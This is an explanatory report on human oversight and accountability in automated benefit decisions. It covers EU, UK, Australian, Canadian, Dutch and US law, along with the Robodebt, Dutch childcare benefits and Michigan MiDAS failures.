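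Joan's official could change the decision but had not seen the payslips. By these standards, the refusal was probably a solely automated decision, despite the approval step. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court reached a similar conclusion about Uber, which had dismissed drivers after software flagged them for fraud. The court found that human involvement in the dismissals had been little more than symbolic.

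Proving this is harder for a single claimant. Joan sees an official's name on her letter, but she won't know how long that official spent on her file unless the agency records the time and a court or regulator obtains the records.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

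The same act makes automation easier. The Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions, but British law now generally permits significant automated decisions, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many disability benefits depend on.

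The British approach makes it clearer who decides, because an agency no longer needs a nominal reviewer to make an ordinary automated refusal lawful. Only people who object then get human attention, and claimants who assume that the computer must be right may be the least likely to object.

### The AI Act: designing a system that people can oversee

While the GDPR mostly gives rights to the person affected, the EU's AI Act puts duties on those who build and use "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, so Joan's risk model would almost certainly count as high-risk.

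The company that supplies a system is usually its *provider* and the agency its *deployer*. An agency can be both, because the definition of provider quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* includes a public authority that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the overseer must be able to do "as appropriate and proportionate".

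| The overseer must be able to | At Joan's agency |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally | Know which records the score uses, and see that refusals have doubled since Monday |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a high score can make a weak draft look convincing |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that 71 out of 100 may not mean a 71% chance of concealed income |
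| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the draft and settle the claim by hand |
| Intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | Halt all refusals while someone investigates |

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the agency, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system's use. A public authority may not use a system that should be registered in the EU's database but isn't. The agency must also tell Joan that it used the system on her.

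Article 26 requires an agency that controls the input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty might have helped Joan more than any override button, because a single month's earnings are a doubtful basis for judging people who work irregular hours. Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, observe that many countries have no tradition of such advance assessments in administration.

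Kastanas and Pavlidis argue that oversight under the Act must be more than formal or symbolic. But most of the Act's wording on oversight concerns what an overseer is able to do, so a provider can supply every function in the table and the official may never use any of them. The exception is remote biometric identification, where software recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14 does not require anyone to verify the individual result when a benefit is refused.

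The division of duties creates a further weakness, because a provider can warn officials about automation bias but does not choose how many drafts they get. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Article 26 could fill part of the gap if a court held that "necessary support" includes enough time. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources in carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

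*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that some organisations have prepared for Article 26 by pointing to a chart of who reports to whom. A chart can show that an official had authority, but an inspector would learn more from the training records, the daily caseload and a sample of files that show what the official opened.

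The Act's duties also depend heavily on how a system is classified. Kastanas and Pavlidis note that a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk duties if its actual use poses little risk, but an unlisted system does not become subject to them just because someone uses it in a sensitive setting. Joan's hand-coded matching program might not count as AI. The agency could then comply fully for the risk model without applying any of the Act's duties to the faulty rule.

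### When the AI Act's duties apply

These duties do not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus, adopted as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It leaves Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

| From | Articles 14 and 26 apply to |
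|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in the Act, including benefit decisions |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030, at the latest | Systems intended for public authorities that were already in use when the rules began to apply |

The last row matters most for agencies. A system already in use when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If Joan's agency installed its risk model in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design, it could run the model for more than two and a half years without meeting the new requirements. The 2030 deadline was already in the original Act, before the postponement.

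The Omnibus also weakened an existing duty to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff who use AI. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement that high-risk systems have competent overseers remains, but agencies will not have to meet it until the dates above.

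The EU justified the delay by saying that standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could also call the changes cosmetic, because the delay does not clarify what effective oversight of a benefit decision involves.

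Until December 2027, an EU claimant like Joan has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law. According to Kastanas and Pavlidis, French law already requires agencies to tell people how far an algorithm contributed to a decision and which data and parameters it used. This duty applies even when the algorithm only assisted the official who signed the decision.

### When no one made up their mind: Australia

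An Australian case from 2018 shows how a rule that only a human mind can make a decision can protect the agency instead of the citizen.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. A tax officer entered some details into a program that generated a letter from a template, and the officer did not check the letter before it went out. According to the letter, Mr Pintarich could settle the debt with a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest. He borrowed money and paid. The tax office later demanded more interest and told him it had sent the letter by mistake.

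The Full Federal Court decided for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision generally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed. There was therefore no decision to give up the interest, and nothing bound the tax office to do so.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, because computers were increasingly producing outcomes without any human mental process. In his view, if an agency sends something that looks like its decision, in circumstances where people would take it for one, the agency should not be able to disown it later by showing that nobody had thought about it.

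The majority's view sensibly aims to stop a printing error from cancelling a tax debt that only an authorised officer may cancel. But it also lets an agency gain from its own inattention. If the system had *granted* Joan the allowance by mistake, the agency might argue that no one had decided to pay her. The dissent fits better with how agencies work, and it still lets them correct errors openly, under rules that protect people who relied on a letter.

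In some fields, including social security and migration, Australia's parliament has declared that a computer's decision counts as that of a minister or department head. These provisions guarantee that the citizen has a decision to appeal and an office that made it. However, they also attribute to a senior official a decision that the official has never seen, and do not by themselves require anyone to look at it.

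After the Robodebt scandal, a royal commission recommended in 2023 a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review, plain-language information for the public, and independent experts able to examine the rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on such a framework in November 2024. A narrower change to privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations under the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, will have to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to such a decision, so an agency cannot avoid it by leaving the last step to an official. Organisations will not have to disclose whether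 anyone checks the program's work.

### Grading the duties by impact: Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, covers both systems that make administrative decisions and systems that help officials make them. Before using one, a department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The answers place the system at one of four levels, ranging from brief and reversible effects to permanent ones.

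The duties increase with the level, including those for outside review, explanation and approval. At levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points and a human must make the final decision. This directs human attention to the decisions with the most serious effects, whereas Italy's rule would require a person for decisions about parking permits as well as the removal of a child.

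The outcome depends on a department's assessment of its own system. The questionnaire produces an impact score, and level III begins just above 50% of the maximum. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards may deduct 15% from the impact score. A benefits system that scores 58%, for example, is at level III, but the deduction lowers its score to below 50% and moves it to level II, where no human has to make the final decision. Safeguards such as testing and consultation may justify that, but they apply to the system as a whole, and the deduction removes a requirement that protected each claimant.

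How a department classifies a wrongful refusal matters just as much. It could reasonably call the loss of an allowance reversible because an appeal restores the money, even though it doesn't restore a flat lost in the meantime. A department that rated the effect as reversible could let a program refuse Joan and still comply with the directive. A department that rated it as more serious would need an official to make the final decision, but that official could still have forty drafts to clear that day.

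## Appeals and inquiries: who answered when automated systems failed

Joan Pruitt's successful appeal did not change the matching rule that had flagged her back pay. Something similar happened on a very large scale in Australia, where the government kept using a method of calculating debts while a tribunal rejected it hundreds of times. Failures in the Netherlands and Michigan had similar features.

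### How an error gets back to the agency

Countries arrange their appeals differently, but most have some version of these channels.

| Channel | What it can see | What it can order | How a bad rule can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | One person's account and whatever staff look up | Nothing; the agency decides whether to act | Staff correct the file and close the complaint |
| Internal review | The whole file | A new decision | The reviewer follows the same instructions |
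| Tribunal | All the evidence, including new evidence | A new decision, binding in that case | The agency treats the ruling as being about one person |
| Court | Whether the decision was lawful | Usually that the agency decide again; sometimes a declaration about the rule | The agency settles before judgment |
| Ombudsman | The agency's practice across many cases | Usually nothing; it recommends and publishes | Officials reject the advice or mislead the investigators |
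| Audit office | Samples, spending and controls | Usually nothing; it reports to parliament | Auditors check that the program follows its rule, but not that the rule is lawful |
| Public inquiry | Documents and testimony from every body involved | Usually nothing; it recommends and refers people for investigation | The inquiry starts years after the harm |

The tribunal is the most useful of these to someone like Joan, because it is cheaper than a court and can replace the decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) describes a tribunal ruling as independent expert feedback for the agency. The report used agency documents and 14 interviews to examine how four Australian federal agencies use that feedback. In many cases the agency sent the tribunal its papers and did not attend the hearing. Some agencies left their in-house lawyers to handle the rulings, and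 the officials who made the original decisions might never hear about the outcome.

Feedback is also slow. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the median case took 16 weeks against Services Australia, which pays social security benefits, and 127 weeks against the Department of Home Affairs. While a case is pending, the agency can apply the disputed rule to other people.

An agency may also continue using a method after a tribunal questions it. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated certain debts. Two months later, the department announced that it would review the affected debts according to its own interpretation of the law. An agency can reasonably disagree with a tribunal, but it can then appeal and let a court decide. If it neither appeals nor complies, each claimant has to win the same argument again.

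### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits. A program compared the earnings employers reported to the tax office with those recipients declared every fortnight. If the figures differed, the recipient had to go online and explain. When someone did not reply, did not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the program divided that total evenly across the fortnights of the period the employer had named, often the whole tax year. Legal entitlement, however, depended on the person's actual earnings in each fortnight.

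An invented case with simplified rules shows the effect. Ellen Marsh packs fruit for the first ten fortnights of the tax year and earns 2,080 Australian dollars (A$) in each. For the other 16 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 in each. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

| For each of the 16 fortnights on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
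|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | 20,800 ÷ 26 = A$800 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | (800 − 100) × 0.5 = A$350 |
| Entitlement | A$500 | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$350 |

The apparent overpayment over 16 fortnights comes to A$5,600. The scheme added a 10% penalty, so Ellen would receive a demand for A$6,160, although she had declared her income correctly and owed nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. It would also have worked for Ellen if her employer had reported the exact dates, because the program would then have assigned all her wages to the ten fortnights before she claimed. But employers only had to give the tax year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation that the method worked especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do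 not coincide.

### Removing the people who checked

For years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services had matched its records with the tax office's and treated a discrepancy as a reason to look into a case. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply more detail. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the new scheme reversed this by treating the employer's figure as sufficient evidence of a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department planned for most cases to involve no staff, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week.

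Recipients now had to do the checking, and the department made it hard. It asked for details of earnings up to five years old, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Its designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and officers who spoke to recipients had instructions to send them back to the website. Some letters went to old addresses. Only about 40% of people had made contact in pilots in 2015, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages alone. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging.

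The rule came from people at several levels. Employees of the department devised the scheme during a government drive for savings. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that legislation would be needed. By March, the proposal for Cabinet said that legislation would not be needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The program later did what its designers intended, but the Cabinet ministers who approved it had not received an honest description of it.

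### Losing in private

The warnings were public within months of the full launch. Newspapers reported debts that were plainly wrong, and in December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister to explain why averaging produced them. Ministers attacked the critics and insisted that nothing had changed.

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, officials at the Department of Social Services supplied a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and withheld the 2014 advice. They handed it over after the Ombudsman pressed them for it, but gave an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. In its April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised many technical faults but accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman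 had relied on the department's own account, and its investigation gave the scheme protection it would not otherwise have had.

Recipients who went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal did much better. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis of averaging, and around 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. The department therefore lost on this issue in about 79% of these decisions, but there were only about 545, roughly one for every 800 people the scheme affected. To appeal, a person had to suspect that the debt was wrong, and the notices did not explain how the department had calculated it.

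Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the decisions in March 2017. He asked the department specific questions about the legality of averaging and invited it to the hearing. The department sent written submissions instead of attending, and left two of the questions unanswered. Carney ruled the method unlawful. The department decided that it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, corrected the individual case and kept using the method.

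The tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, but an appeal to the second tier would usually have led to a published ruling. Kyrou quotes advice from May 2018 against one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that the government never appealed any of 220 first-tier rulings that the debts were invalid, and did not tell all the tribunal's other members about them. The department justified its position by pointing out that some members had accepted averaging. That was a poor reason not to appeal, since an appeal might have produced a definite answer.

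The rulings did not circulate widely inside the department either. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, told the Royal Commission she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The head of the department, who had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, did not hear about the adverse ones.

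The courts had more power to stop the scheme, but the department could also avoid a judgment. In 2018 it received a draft opinion from outside solicitors that averaging was not permissible, but it never had the draft finalised or acted on it. When a recipient named Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes the case that followed, in which the department had claimed A$2,754 from Deanna Amato, written to an old address and seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt. After the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt, the government conceded, and in November 2019 the court declared Amato's debt invalid. That month the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages, about two years and eight months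 after Carney's ruling.

### Who paid and who answered

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2021, the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of a further A$112 million, including legal costs. Jenkins (2021) reports in *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* that the judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration".

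The claimants' lawyers later appealed against their own settlement because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence they did not have in 2021. A new settlement, approved on 23 June 2026, adds A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which would make the average A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, nine years after the Amato case.

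The Royal Commission began in 2022, after the government responsible for the scheme lost an election. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, far more than any tribunal member could see. In its July 2023 report, the commission found Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and described dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. It referred individuals for further investigation in a sealed chapter.

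Those investigations had all finished by March 2026. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed that decision and began work in April 2025. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when Cabinet approved the scheme.

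The Royal Commission referred Morrison for allowing Cabinet to be misled. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the anti-corruption body found that, because of shortcomings in the departments, he did not see that the advice was misleading. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says the result clears him of misleading Cabinet.

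The anti-corruption commission referred nobody for prosecution. It explained that key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial, and that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. When an inquiry can compel people to speak, the public is more likely to learn what happened, but prosecutors may have less evidence they can use. The scheme had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She told the Australian Associated Press that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

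People who supplied evidence may also have risked mistreatment. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports a staff member's allegation that she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission.

### Repairing the channels

Many of the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern how bad news reaches someone who can act on it. Services Australia would have to identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues and bring them to the attention of senior officers. Officials would have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. The commission also proposed a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government counts 56 recommendations and says it accepted all of them, at least in principle. The commission's list has 57, including a repeal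 of the exemption for Cabinet documents in the freedom of information law, which the government did not adopt.

A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems in the caseload. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must normally take into account. A revived Administrative Review Council can also investigate systemic problems.

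Kyrou was confident that these changes together would prevent another Robodebt, and thought they would have led the tribunal to confront the scheme by March 2017. He was president of the old tribunal and then of the new one, so he was assessing reforms to his own institution. He also conceded that the department could have found a way to avoid a ruling from the panel, much as it avoided one in Masterton's case by reducing her debt to zero. The duty to report systemic problems is harder to evade, because it doesn't depend on any one case reaching a decision.

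### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded childcare benefits back from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom it treated as fraudsters. Much of the harm came from a severe reading of the law and from the way officials pursued suspected fraud. A discriminatory algorithm was also involved, and people often blame the scandal on it.

The authority paid the benefit in advance and settled the amount later, and parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If a parent could not prove having paid the full share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit. A mother who received 10,000 euros and could not account for 200 of her own contribution would owe 10,000. The authority maintained that the statute left it no choice, and for years the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed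 its position and held that the same statute allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. Parliament had written a harsh law, but the authority and the court had made it all-or-nothing. The Council of State later admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

Officials made this worse. An anti-fraud team stopped benefits for whole groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency. In the best-known case, around 300 families lost their benefits in 2014 without individual evidence against them. The authority asked parents for documents without telling them what was missing, and courts received incomplete files. Parents the authority labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

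The *risk-classification model* was a separate system, in use from 2013. Trained on earlier applications, it scored each new one by how likely it was to contain errors and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for a manual check. For part of that time, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful, and in December 2021 fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

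The model therefore affected who came under scrutiny, but officials were formally free to find nothing wrong. Officials, not the model, selected the 300 families, targeting them because of the agency they used. The decision to withdraw a parent's whole benefit over a small shortfall did not come from the model either. A fair model would have spread the harm differently but left most of its causes in place. Still, the model's discrimination was a separate wrong, and parents could hardly appeal against it because they did not know the model had scored them.

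Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the families, pursued the matter for years, later with help from journalists and members of parliament including Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. In March 2017, the month of Carney's ruling in Australia, the tax authority's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors ignored the memo, and parliament did not see it until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation.

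*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, criticised the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for the law and the administrative courts for upholding the strict interpretation. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the elections already due in March and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation because they considered the tax authority immune as part of the state and saw insufficient grounds to suspect individual officials.

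Compensating the victims has taken longer than issuing the original demands. The government offered every recognised victim at least 30,000 euros, and more to those who could show greater losses. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, but many were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses. An official has to reconstruct an old file for each of those claims, which is one reason the state takes much longer to correct bad decisions than to issue them in bulk.

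### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched the state's unemployment insurance records for discrepancies and could find a claimant guilty of fraud with no staff involved. One of its methods was to spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks, so a person who had worked for only part of the quarter could appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

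MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If no answer came within about ten days, the system could treat the discrepancy as deliberate. Claimants then had to repay the benefits, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. Many learned of the accusation only when the state began taking the money, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. The agency had cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS, so people who telephoned had trouble reaching anyone.

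Lawyers and a university law clinic noticed the pattern in their clients' cases, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. It later reviewed its past decisions and first reported that 93% of 22,427 automated findings were wrong. The fuller review, published in 2017, compared two groups.

| How the agency had reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
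|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some involvement of staff | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Cases with staff involvement had a much lower error rate, which supports keeping people in the process. But the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so staff may have received cases with clearer evidence. Even with staff involved, 44% of fraud findings were wrong, which is a bad result for any process, automated or not. Adding staff will not help much if they too treat an unanswered questionnaire as proof of dishonesty.

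The state refunded about 21 million dollars by 2017, replaced the agency's director and lowered the penalties for fraud. In a separate class action, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan argued that it could not be sued for damages of this kind. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it could be, because the claimants alleged that the state had taken their property without due process. Michigan settled for 20 million dollars that October. Refunds could not reverse the bankruptcies that some claimants had gone through in the meantime.

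### Was the machine the reason nobody answered?

If clerks had carried out the same instructions by hand, averaging would still have given Ellen a false debt. The Dutch authority would still have reclaimed 10,000 euros over a missing 200, and a Michigan clerk told to record silence as fraud would have accused the same people. In each case, people made the harmful rule and could have changed it.

But the clerks would have been much slower, and some would probably have objected. Before automation, Australia's compliance officers telephoned people and asked employers for payslips. Automation removed the staff most likely to notice that a debt made no sense, and let a department send as many notices in a week as it had once reviewed in a year. Australia and Michigan had built what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy. The machine's operational autonomy contributed to the scale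 of the harm and made it harder for recipients to find anyone to ask.

Machine autonomy explains the original errors better than it explains the failure to answer for them afterwards. In Australia, people are documented to have withheld legal advice, misled the Ombudsman and avoided a published ruling. Dutch officials shelved a memo that described the problem accurately. Michigan's agency is the best candidate for a failure caused by autonomy, because no official had considered the evidence for some 40,000 fraud findings, so none could be asked about it. Even there, the agency had chosen to run the system that way, and the court treated the state as responsible without needing to find a clerk who had made the mistake.

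The opacity of the Dutch model comes closest to being a problem with the technology itself. An official who does not know why the model selected a file cannot explain the suspicion to the parent. But the tax authority needed no special insight into the model to discover that it used nationality as an input, because the authority's own staff had put it there.

Accountability in these cases was mostly late and uneven, but it did not vanish. Organisations paid out public money, and one government resigned. Individuals faced fewer consequences, partly because of the problem of many hands and partly because of immunities and rules of evidence that long predate computers.

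Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written, and the Dutch model only sorted applications for officials to check. None of the three was an AI agent of the kind agencies are now trying out, so they are a limited guide for an agency that wants to use one. Carney could rule against averaging itself because Robodebt treated everyone the same way. An agent might wrong one claimant by misreading a payslip and the next by writing to the wrong employer, and a tribunal that saw the two appeals months apart might not connect them. The agent's developers might also be able to say honestly that they had not foreseen either mistake, which the designers of averaging could not say. But a complete log of an agent's actions could give a tribunal better evidence than the bare debt notices that Australians received.

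These cases are also unusual because a government sets up a royal commission or a parliamentary inquiry only after a failure has become large and public, and usually when people already suspect misconduct. An agency that corrected a bad rule after its third lost appeal would face no inquiry, and neither would one whose small errors affected people who never complained. The inquiries therefore provide good evidence about how these three failures happened, but none about how often automated systems fail or how often an ordinary appeal is enough to correct them.

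## Whether a human should have the last word

The inquiries into Robodebt and similar failures asked who was at fault. Whether Joan Pruitt was owed a human decision is a separate question, because if she was, even a correct automated refusal would wrong her.

What Joan is owed may depend on the kind of decision, so it helps to test each argument on three versions of her claim:

- *A mechanical entitlement.* The law grants a fixed allowance to anyone who earned less than 1,500 euros in a month. Wages count in the month when the employee earned them, and officials have no discretion.
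- *A judgement of need.* The law grants a supplement to people who would otherwise suffer "undue hardship", and does not define the term.
- *An accusation of fraud.* The agency finds that Joan deliberately concealed 900 euros, fines her and bars her from benefits for a year.

"The last word" is also ambiguous. A person could have it on Joan's claim, on the rule for all such claims, or on whether the agency uses the system at all.

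### A feature nobody anticipated

Any rule or model sorts people into groups. The matching program grouped Joan with everyone whose tax record exceeded their declared earnings, and most of those people may have concealed income. A fair decision about her depended on the back pay, which the rule did not cover. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) calls the ideal at stake *individual justice*, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal.

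The argument is most convincing for the judgement of need, because no list of circumstances could cover every kind of hardship. One claimant may have to live near a particular hospital, and another may have lost a deposit to fraud. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. If a model scored hardship from rent and income alone, the agency would be assessing need more narrowly than the law requires.

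Individual justice matters less for the mechanical entitlement. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that a law often fixes the relevant facts in advance, so unexpected ones make no difference. Joan's back pay does matter, because she earned it before March, but the agency only has to record it in the right month, which requires no judgment.

People also generalise. An experienced official recognises late wages partly because Joan's file resembles others. Machines are no longer limited to features that someone listed beforehand, since a language model can read a letter in which Joan explains the back pay. To show that a person must decide, a defender of Binns's view would therefore need to argue that machines lack the judgement, or the standing, to determine how such a fact should affect the decision.

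*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) applies a similar ideal to the rule rather than to the decision-maker. It proposes judging a rule by how far it considers the individual, how uncertain its results are and how much harm it may do. By this test, an agency might use a fairly crude rule to set a small supplement, but not to find someone guilty of fraud.

A finding that 90% of claimants with Joan's income gap conceal earnings is also open to the objection that it would be the same whether or not Joan concealed anything. Huq illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it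 was blue. Huq argues that penalties based on statistical evidence of this kind do not deter, because honest people in the same group face them too. In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera objects to predictive tools in criminal justice on moral grounds, arguing that punishing people on the basis of predictions violates their right to be treated as individuals, and that making the predictions fairer would not solve the problem.

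Both objections concern the evidence more than who makes the decision. A machine could examine Joan's payslips, and an official could fine her based only on the 90% figure. The objections show that the agency must find out what Joan did, but not that a person must do the checking.

### Dignity

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that it matters who decides, and he objects to replacing judges with AI even if its rulings were just as correct. In his view, the rule of law mainly serves respect for people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from their inclinations, weigh the reasons for an action and decide. A judge with this capacity can commit to the law and take responsibility for a ruling. Current AI cannot make commitments, so it cannot be answerable in the same way.

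Tasioulas thinks a decision made by someone answerable for it has value in itself, even to a person who loses and disagrees. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami's report that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing the human might make more errors. Tasioulas argues that a judge answers to one person for one decision. A defender of automation could reply that designers and managers answer for the system, but in his view they answer to everyone it affects for its general design.

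Huq doubts that human decision-makers reliably show this respect. In a welfare office with a heavy caseload, a claimant may have to reveal personal failings to a powerful stranger who judges them hastily or dislikes them. An impersonal machine may then protect their dignity better. Joan might prefer entering her debts in a form to describing them to an official.

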